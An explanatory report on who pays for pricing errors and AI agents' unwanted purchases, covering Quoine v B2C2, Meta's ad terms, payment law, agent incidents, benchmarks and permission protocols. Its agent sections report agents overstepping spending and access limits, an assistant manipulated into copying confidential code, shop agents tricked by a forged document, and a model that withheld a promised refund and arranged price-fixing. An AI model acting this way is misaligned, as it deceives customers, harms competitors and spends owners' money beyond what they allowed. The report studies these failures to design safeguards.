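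Some online sellers refuse to send mispriced goods and write to explain the error, usually with a small gift, according to The Conversation's *Amazon price glitch*. Whether they may refuse depends on whether a contract exists.

### When a wrong price binds the seller

In English law and the systems based on it, a price on a web page is usually an invitation to buy. The customer's order is the offer, and the contract forms when the seller accepts it. Many shops state in their terms that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods, which gives them time to catch a wrong price. A shop loses that chance if it accepts orders by automatic email as soon as they are placed.

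Software can complete a contract without anyone knowing. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) cites an English case in which insurers were bound by policies that brokers' software had issued automatically, even though the insurers didn't know about them.

A seller may still escape a contract if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers quoted a price per pound for hare skins when they meant per piece. The earlier negotiations and trade custom made the error obvious, so the buyer could not enforce the deal.

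In Singapore, such a contract is void if the buyer actually knew of the mistake, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the buyer merely should have known, a court can set the contract aside only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably. English courts don't seem to offer this second remedy.

The customer who ordered 59 mobile phones for 59p would have struggled to claim they didn't know the price was a mistake. But someone who bought $200 shoes for $49.95 from 6pm.com, a discount shop, could reasonably have thought they were on sale. Many 6pm.com customers might therefore have had a good case for keeping the goods, so honouring the orders may have cost the company less than it appeared to.

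The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, such as the price, not just the seller's reasons for agreeing to it. In a 2008 English case, two companies settled a claim over a delayed ship. One had calculated the amount using the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood.

This distinction could hurt sellers who use repricers. If an employee types £1.00 instead of £100, the price is a mistake. But if a repricer correctly applies its rule to a wrong cost or a nonexistent delivery charge, a court might find that the seller offered the price its software was meant to produce.

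### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means placing standing offers to buy and sell so that customers can always trade. A program set these offers by checking prices elsewhere. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program, so the program could no longer get prices and stopped placing offers.

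The remaining offers dwindled over the next six days. On 19 April, Quoine's system calculated from the few left that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency Ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm with its own automated software. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback for when the exchange showed too few offers to calculate a price. The fallback was 10 bitcoins per Ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 Ether, worth about 12 bitcoins at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoins. The two customers did not have that many bitcoins, so their balances went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

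Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". In a risk statement posted on its website a month before the trades, Quoine said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because its two customers had been mistaken about the price. The judges rejected this argument by four to one. Both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers' actual mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail, and that assumption was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

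The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had counted. Because no person had made the trades and the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, the judges examined the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from it. Knowledge gained after the programming also counts, up to the moment of the trade, so a firm cannot discover an error and leave its program running to exploit it.

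Boonen had first set the fallback very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoins and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The choice was opportunistic but not sinister. Quoine therefore lost the breach of contract claim, and the judge left damages for a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen himself suspected a fault by 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought Quoine should have been able to cancel the trades, since it could reverse them without harming B2C2 or anyone else. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that the parties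 had chosen a way of trading that allowed no final check of the price before a trade went through.

The majority's test makes trades more certain, but it can treat identical purchases differently. Suppose a shop mistakenly lists a £100 costume for 1p, and two resellers' programs each buy one. One reseller wrote its program to look for misplaced decimal points. The other's program buys anything priced at least 20% below resale value. Under the majority's test, the shop could probably cancel the first sale but perhaps not the second. Mance's test would let it cancel both.

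Neither test settles what happens when an AI agent makes the purchase. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An agent built on a language model may give different responses to the same input, and nobody has written a rule for each purchase. If the agent records in its log that a price looks like an error and orders 50 anyway, a court could treat the log as evidence of knowledge or look only at the owner's instructions.

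### What a platform gains from a fault

An advertising platform earns money when its customers overspend. Pixel Envy remarks sarcastically that Meta's bugs often seem to benefit the company. No public evidence shows that Meta caused or tolerated the 2023 fault on purpose, but Meta had less to lose from it than its advertisers did.

Suppose an advertiser spends $40,000 a year on a platform and a fault wastes another $5,000. If the platform refuses a refund, it keeps the $5,000 but risks losing a year's business. On these figures, the platform makes more money by refusing unless that raises the chance of the advertiser leaving by more than 12.5 percentage points. A small shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook is unlikely to leave, but a large advertiser can move its spending more easily, so Meta has a commercial reason to treat large advertisers better.

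Distrust has not visibly hurt Meta's sales. Its advertising revenue grew by 26% in the quarter it reported in October 2026, more from higher prices than from additional ads, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*. Rijo also reports that Meta's existing terms limit its liability to $100 or the fees an advertiser paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. An advertiser that paid $20,000 in that period could recover at most $20,000, however many sales it lost because of a fault.

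### Meta's new terms

In October 2026, Meta proposed terms that would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change in their ads. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the trade magazine Adweek found the clause. Earlier terms held advertisers responsible for the output of Meta's AI tools only if they chose to use them. The new clause also covered features that Meta switched on itself, and a business would have accepted it by continuing to advertise.

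The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into an AI feature without its knowledge.

The terms were due to take effect on 30 October. Meta first postponed them to 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*) and then indefinitely. It promised to consult the industry and said that the existing terms would remain in place meanwhile (Reuters, 2026, *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns*). On 5 November, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) quoted the company as saying that it was "pausing the changes".

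Most of the opposition concerned a different clause, which would have let Meta's software collect material from businesses' websites. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reports that a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies and that Britain's competition authority opened an investigation. Meta could therefore satisfy these critics and still bring back the clause on AI edits. Adweek describes that clause as covering the content of ads, so it would not clearly apply to a fault in how fast Meta spends a budget.

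### Purchases an agent was not meant to make

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for under $100, and it buys $400 boots. The customer gave the agent permission to pay, but not for the boots.

In the United States, who pays depends partly on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), this rule presumes that a payment is authorized if the customer gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Similarly, under the regulation's official commentary, if a relative or co-worker spends more than the customer allowed, the customer bears the whole loss until telling the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

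By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a transfer that a thief makes with stolen login details as unauthorized (*Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, answer from 2021). A customer who reports the theft in time typically loses at most $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The customer could therefore lose more from an agent's $400 mistake than from a thief's $400 purchase.

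Credit card rules leave more room for a dispute. A payment counts as authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the law lets cardholders dispute some purchases of goods on other grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine expects many unwanted purchases to end in returns or chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment. The shop may then pay for an error it did not make.

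Goodwin's reading is not settled law. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E gives no clear answer when an agent orders the wrong item or quantity. CBA, the American consumer banks' association, says that existing protections have an "uncertain application" to agents' payments. Its members have a direct stake in the answer because banks must reimburse most unauthorized transfers. Regulation E protects only consumers, so a company whose agent overspends from a business account must rely mainly on its contracts.

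*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that card networks could settle many disputes before the courts do, because their private rules determine how banks and shops handle a contested payment. According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for platforms that run agents but no separate dispute rules. A dispute over an agent's unwanted purchase therefore has to fit one of Visa's existing categories.

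European rules are also unfinished. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering delegated authority and accountability. In guidance published in November, the FCA told firms to work out which of their agents' activities need its authorization, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Chargeflow reports that the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, would require settings for consumers to control agents that make contracts for them. On 2 December, RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* still treated the question of who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying as open.

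Applying even a clear rule would require evidence of what the customer had asked for. A bank may see that an agent spent $400 without seeing the instruction to stay under $100. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Unless the customer or the agent's operator has kept a reliable record of the instruction, the bank cannot tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind.

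## AI agents with money: what has gone wrong and what tests show

It is easier to work out what a customer wanted from a repricer than from an AI agent, because the seller's rule is on file and the same prices always produce the same response. An AI agent has only a goal in ordinary language. A language model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as a web search, an email or a payment. Another program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model then chooses again, and this continues until it judges the task finished or something stops it.

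An agent can therefore spend money in ways its owner never considered. A fixed program that hits an error stops or repeats the same step, but an agent may also try another approach. Some agents can also start other agents to share the work. If one agent starts three others, and each of those starts three more, there are 121 agents after four rounds. Even if each spends only $2, the total is still $242.

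Other people can also manipulate an agent. Unlike a repricer, which takes only a number from a competitor's listing, an agent reads emails and web pages that may contain arguments or instructions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, persuaded a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. The assistant then copied confidential code to an outside account that the testers controlled. A list of permitted websites did not prevent this because the account was on GitHub, a code-hosting site the company had approved.

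Running the model costs money too, even if the agent buys nothing. At each step the model usually has to process the whole record again, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and processing a million tokens costs $5. The total for *n* steps is

**$0.01 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

This comes to about $50 for 100 steps and $201 for 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. AI companies often charge less for text the model has already processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

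### An empty field in a ledger

An accounting agent at a global financial services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the case, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail. The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in the company's ledger. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format records failed. It then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software (API calls). It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

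These figures imply an average of $3.33 a call and at least $833 a minute. A hard cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent within 72 seconds. A limit on attempts per record could have stopped it even sooner, without anyone having to guess a sensible budget, because no ledger entry needs thousands of corrections. Churchill recommends checking a spending limit and a rate limit before every paid call, and having the agent stop and ask a person when a tool fails.

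The accounts all go back to one source, Mandiant's report, so the evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Churchill relied on news coverage of that report, and the company is anonymous. Churchill also does not say which service charged so much per call. Reading a record of about 670,000 tokens would cost $3.33 at the price in the example above, but an expensive outside data service is just as possible.

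### Servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked its administrators for help joining so that it could index the network. Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the message in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent's operator, who used the name JertLinc, had given it a key to an account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers by the hour.

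The agent said its instructions did not allow it to write code in shared repositories, which DN42 members use to register. The administrators told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission. Its instructions evidently did not stop it from renting servers, which cost far more than editing a registration file.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that planned to scan DN42, a hobby network, at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case a machine failed. It chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each for a job that a $5-to-$10-a-month server could have handled. When the installation hit errors, the agent reran the whole process, and each attempt started more servers. The operator shut it down after about 24 hours and owed $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

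Cross wrongly identifies Lan Tian as the operator, so the article's other details may also be wrong. But server prices support its explanation of the bill. Servers of this size cost roughly $2 an hour at Amazon's standard American rates, so five would have cost about $240 a day. Most of the bill must have come from something else, plausibly duplicate installations. An agent that chose the same oversized servers but stopped after one failed attempt would have done little damage.

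Amazon charges for outgoing data, which may have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post includes the headings "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggests that some members were trying to make the scan more expensive. An agent that deals with strangers in public gives them a way to spend its owner's money, even if they gain nothing from it.

Cross also presents the agent as having resisted shutdown. Members of the network tried to distract it and exhaust its working memory, and it kept going, but they did not control its Amazon account. The operator, who did control the account, was able to turn the agent off.

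The account key was due to expire the following week, which set a rough time limit, but seven days at the average rate of $272 an hour would have cost about $46,000. InfoQ (2026) notes a related weakness in cloud budgets, which rely on billing data and so work "at invoice time". An alert triggered by the command to start a server would arrive while the agent was still on its first installation.

Both cases, like the automatic refills at Maxio, concern computing bills. The agents wasted money on the computing they used to do a job and did not buy advertising or goods.

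For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera examined more than 7,200 public reports and confirmed 344 cases of damage caused by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. It found that 188 of them involved no outside attacker. The cases include runaway spending and unauthorized financial operations, but also deleted databases and service outages, so neither count shows how common financial losses are. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of damage.

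### A shop in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered supplies and answered customers in Anthropic's chat system, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. Over about a month, the value of the business fell from around $1,000 to less than $800.

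Much of the loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one, others did the same, and the agent began to stock what it called specialty metal items. It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. A price floor based on cost, like the one calculated earlier for a board game, would have blocked these sales whatever the agent had told its customers.

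Customers also got discounts by asking for them. The agent handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

Suppose a snack costs the shop $10 and sells for $12. With 25% off, the price is $9 and the shop loses $1. Nearly every customer was entitled to this discount.

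The agent also missed a chance to make a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Spending caps and price floors can't prevent this kind of mistake.

The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had tools that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer a price. Because the model and the tools both changed, it is unclear how much each contributed, but Anthropic thought the required checks had helped most.

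Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive to keep the first one disciplined. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An approval step adds little protection if the approver can be persuaded by the same arguments as the agent it supervises.

At the end of 2025, The Wall Street Journal ran a harsher test, with a version of the shop in its newsroom. Staff persuaded the agent to give its goods away, partly by using a forged document about decisions by the company's board, and the agent also bought a PlayStation to give away. The newspaper reported the results in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars*. Reporters looking for a story push harder than ordinary shoppers, but probably no harder than the bargain hunters who bought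 up RepricerExpress customers' stock.

### A simulated vending machine

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

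The bad runs often began with a small mistake about deliveries. On the delivery date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, tried to stock the machine and failed. In one run, it concluded that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. A spending cap would not have helped, because the agent had stopped spending and the business was losing money by standing idle.

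*Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, simulates a year of business in a harsher market than the original test. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries go wrong and customers demand refunds. Among the first models tested, Gemini 3 Pro turned its $500 into about $5,500. GPT-5.1 ended with about $1,500, partly because it trusted its suppliers too readily and paid as much as $2.40 for a can of soda. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could have earned about $63,000.

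A higher balance can also hide bad conduct. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made about $8,000, the highest result at the time. The agent had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. In a version of the test with competing vending machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which helps explain the behaviour but doesn't excuse it. A real owner who watched only the balance would not have noticed a problem until a customer or a competition authority complained.

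### Paying twice for the same data

The most detailed test of individual payments uses much more recent models. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a wallet of USDC, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar, and had them buy data for financial clients. Each model attempted the same 80 payment tasks, for 960 runs in total. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real, so the researchers could compare each charge with the seller's quote, the goods delivered and the agent's own expense report.

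The agents could do this work when nothing encouraged them to overpay. In one task, they had to find the combined value of two companies. All 12 models bought the same two share prices and two filings, spent three cents and gave the right answer.

Other tasks contained traps. A seller might quote more than its listed price, deliver the wrong item or ask the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Another trap was a payee that looked like the right one. The agents had access to the listed prices and their own purchase history, and could have caught many of these problems by checking them.

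In all, 175 of the 960 runs failed. The researchers gave each failed run one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Paid twice for the same thing | 55 |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Unsupported evidence, or a problem with a delivery | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

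The request for a second payment was the most effective trap. Agents encountered it 108 times and paid 52 times (48%). They accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price (17%). These inflated quotes led to more bad payments overall because agents encountered them about three times as often.

A small program could catch most of these simple mistakes by comparing each charge with the receipts and the listed price, and blocking any that did not match. Preventing every failure in the first two rows would have cut the failure rate from 18% to 7% at best, since some of those agents would presumably have made another mistake later.

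### Within budget and still cheated

The benchmark divides its tasks into three groups by their main difficulty. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of tasks each completed correctly.

| Model | Calculation (27 tasks) | Keeping to a budget (27 tasks) | Adversarial transactions (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 96.2% |
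| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.6% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Beam 1.0 | 81.5% | 85.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9% | 100% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed every budget task but only seven of the 26 adversarial ones. An owner who tested it only on budgets would have thought it as reliable as GPT-6 Astra. Beam 1.0 did worse on budgets but much better against dishonest sellers, so the models rank differently on the two kinds of task.

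A budget does not stop an agent from paying twice for the same item, as one pair of runs shows. A client had set a limit of $0.024 for data about three companies and some bets. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made 12 purchases at $0.001. One seller then asked each model for another $0.001 for a filing it had already paid for. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.01, bringing its total to $0.022. Sonnet paid the extra charge, for a total of $0.013. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet, although Sonnet had spent less and had almost half its budget left.

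The grading in this case is debatable. If the sums were 10,000 times larger, a buyer who had already paid $10 for a document would have to choose between paying the same seller another $10 and paying someone else $100. Many people would reluctantly pay the $10. But an agent that always gives in is easy to exploit, because the seller can keep asking. Sonnet had $0.011 left, enough for 11 more charges. Across all 80 tasks, it met this trap nine times and paid every time, while Opus refused all nine, so Sonnet was probably not weighing the cost on each occasion.

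The best models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Fable 5.2 passed 25 of the adversarial tasks, compared with 20 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. But 80 tasks are too few to show that errors are extremely rare. A model with a true error rate of almost 4% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 80 without an error. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a month could expect nearly 40 errors.

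The rates also depend on how many traps the researchers set. Most ordinary sellers do not ask for payment twice, so an agent that fails a third of these tasks won't necessarily lose money on a third of its real purchases. Real failure rates could also be higher, because fraudsters can study a popular model and repeat whatever works on it. The benchmark used tiny budgets, and an agent might behave differently with $10,000 at stake. The sellers were simulated and shared one receiving wallet, and the benchmark counted one run for each model and task.

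Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which created the benchmark and runs the gateway the models used. BlockRun therefore has a commercial interest in agents that buy things and in customers who compare models before choosing one. It has published its results and examples, so others can check the payment records. It recommends giving a model spending power according to its measured performance, with receipt and price checks before payment. This advice is sensible, even if it also suits BlockRun's business.

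### The cost of the model itself

The benchmark's client budgets covered only what the agents paid to sellers. In a second part of the test, the models answered 76 research questions using live financial data. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the best answers and spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data. Running the model cost another $2.20 per question, so a limit on purchases would have left 99.7% of the spending uncontrolled.

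Buying more data did not reliably produce better answers. On a question about whether traders could profit from a price difference between markets after fees, GPT-6 Astra spent $0.022 on two searches and a web page, and scored 81 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $0.060 on eight purchases and ran out of steps without submitting an answer. On another question, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches for $0.030, but Sol scored 100 and Luna scored zero.

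The researchers combine these results into an estimate of waste, which ranges from $21.00 per $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.80 for GPT-6 Luna. The estimate includes much more than money taken by dishonest sellers. A failed payment task counts entirely as waste, including the cost of running the model, so a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can make a run costing more than 40 cents count as waste. For research questions, an answer that earns 80% of the marks counts as 20% waste. Nearly all of Fable's $21 comes from imperfect research answers, and none comes from payment errors.

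A cheaper model can still be the better choice when little money is at stake. Fable 5.2 cost $1.43 per payment task on average and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna cost seven cents and made them on 32.5% of tasks. The extra cost of Fable is worth paying if the average error costs more than

**($1.433 − $0.069) ÷ 0.325 ≈ $4.20**

The duplicate charges in the benchmark were far smaller than that, but a company buying $500 of advertising at a time would easily reach that level. The calculation also leaves out the cost to the client of Luna's wrong answers.

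### Telling an agent what a job is worth

Owners often leave the budget out of their instructions. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to build "the best app you can" with certain features. A human contractor would ask how much the customer wanted to spend, but an agent may take the request literally and keep improving the app, or start a discussion among several agents that never ends. The economists also heard of a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token allowance.

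A usage limit stops this but may leave the work unfinished. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments that instead divided a fixed budget among the stages of a project, such as planning, writing code and testing, in two ways. In one, an AI agent decided how much each stage got. In the other, the agent only estimated how the quality of each stage would improve with more money, and a conventional algorithm used these estimates to divide the budget.

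Suppose a project has two stages, code and testing, and $10 to spend in blocks of $5. The first $5 spent on code adds 50 points of quality and the next $5 adds 10. For testing, the first $5 adds 30 points and the next adds 20. Spending all $10 on code gives 60 points, spending it all on testing gives 50, and spending $5 on each gives 80. The best split is obvious with two stages, but the number of possible splits grows quickly with more stages and smaller blocks.

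The algorithm preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have achieved. Its advantage was larger on harder projects and grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of unrestricted spending. In early experiments, agents could predict roughly what different tasks would need but were worse at turning those predictions into a good plan. Owners can therefore use an agent's cost estimates without letting it decide how to divide the money.

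## Limits built for AI agents: ad accounts, wallets and payment permissions

Preventing an agent from deciding how a budget is divided only works if the agent cannot reach the rest of the money. That depends on which requests the ad platform, shop or wallet will accept from the agent. Since 2025, several companies have written permissions specifically for agents. Most of these permissions adapt older caps and checks, and some have the same weaknesses.

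### What an agent may change in an ad account

Agents can connect to advertising accounts through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools. Google and Amazon at first let agents only read accounts. Meta's connection let them create and edit whole campaigns from its launch in April 2026. In August, X, formerly Twitter, chose a level of access between these two, as described in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026). TikTok, Pinterest and Snapchat have also announced connections, according to *X launches MCP server* (Hutchinson, 2026).

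X offers agents 23 tools. Thirteen retrieve information, such as a campaign's results, and ten change the account. Every campaign an agent creates starts paused and spends nothing until it is activated. As a harmless trial, X suggests that users ask for a paused campaign with a $10 daily budget and a $1 bid. From that one request, the agent looks up a payment source, creates the campaign, adds a group of ads and sets the audience.

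Rijo describes the pause as a human checkpoint, but two of the ten tools activate campaigns and groups of ads. A single permission covers all changes to campaigns, so an advertiser apparently cannot let an agent create a campaign without also letting it start one. Human approval therefore depends on the AI program the advertiser uses. Somebody sees the activation if the program requires approval for every tool call, but if the owner has turned that requirement off, the agent can create a campaign and start it seconds later.

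The pause also doesn't protect campaigns that are already running. X's announcement mentions adjusting budgets and expanding successful campaigns, so an agent could presumably raise a live campaign from $10 to $10,000 a day without creating a new one. The agent uses the login of the person who connected it, so it can reach every account that person can. If an agency employee who manages 40 clients connected it, it could reach all 40 clients' accounts. A simple limit would be to sign in as a user with access to only one client.

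Google's Ads MCP server still doesn't let agents change budgets, campaigns, bids or keywords. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that version 0.0.6, released on 2 November 2026, added the first four tools that can change an account. They create assets (pieces of an advertisement, such as text, images and links), upload videos and manage labels. Each change goes through a dry run, which previews it without making it, and a checksum, a short code calculated from the data. The checksum can confirm that the final change matches the preview, but not that a person read the preview.

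Labels can still affect spending indirectly. If an advertiser has a script that doubles the budget of every campaign labelled "sale", an agent that can attach labels but not edit budgets could double any campaign's budget by giving it that label.

The new tools are on by default, but Google's guide, last updated on 30 October, still described the server as strictly read-only. A company that approved the server on that basis could give its agents write access just by installing the new version. It can switch the tools off in a configuration file, but only if it knows they exist. A read-only account login would be a firmer limit because it would not depend on the software version.

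### How a customer's permission reaches the shop

An ad platform can check what an account's owner allows, but a shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent needs some other proof of permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to provide this proof. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a system built around mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has allowed an agent to do.

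Take the customer from the earlier example, who asked for running shoes under $100 and got $400 boots. With AP2, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other sets the maximum payment.
2. A confirmation screen shows both to the customer, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The screen must run on fixed code, not on a language model. The signed mandates name the agent's digital key, so another program cannot use them.
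3. The customer leaves. The agent finds a pair for $89, and the shop signs a record of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for this particular order.
5. The customer's wallet provider compares the payment with the customer's limits. If it fits, the provider releases a payment token tied to the order.
6. The shop checks the items against the customer's list, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order. Both return signed receipts.

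The $400 boots would fail on both price and item, whether the agent had misread the request or a web page had tricked it. The signed mandates would also give a bank evidence of what the customer had asked for. If the customer is still there when the order is ready, they approve it directly and the agent needs no advance permission.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the size of each payment, the total budget, the payees, the payment methods, and when and how often the agent may pay. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a company that receives a limit it does not recognise to treat the check as failed, which is much safer than ignoring the limit. But every limit is optional, so a mandate that names a shop but no amount would permit a payment of any size there.

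The published examples are also inconsistent about units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, yet one example gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A longer example writes 20000 for $200. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment of $20,000, the same kind of mistake as Bithumb's payout in bitcoins instead of won.

One mandate might also pay for several orders. Suppose a manipulated agent uses the shoe mandate to approve $95 orders at ten permitted shops at once. Each order is below the $100 limit, but together they cost $950. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent to avoid signing overlapping orders unless it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that fixed code check each order before the agent's key signs it. Wallet providers and card networks may independently reject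 overlapping orders, but they do not have to, so the only compulsory check against this attack is on the agent's side.

### Card tokens and crypto wallets

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that shops, card issuers and card networks do not yet routinely share information about what a customer has authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments made by agents and asked for comments.

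Under AP2, a card network can already limit what an agent spends by issuing a token that replaces the card details and works only for the approved order, even if the token is stolen. The wallet provider gets the token by sending the network the customer's mandate.

Programs that buy data from one another can use x402, a protocol named after the web's old status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent pays, often in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with proof of payment. The seller sets the price, and nothing in this exchange shows how much the agent's owner is willing to spend, so the wallet has to supply that limit.

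*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a wallet for AI agents that checks each payment before signing it. It checks the amount, time, recipient, blockchain and transaction type, whether the recipient is new, the balance that would remain, and the budget. Payments that pass go through automatically, and the others wait for the owner's approval. Important changes to the limits, such as a higher spending cap, require a fingerprint or a similar check.

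| System | Amount | Seller | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
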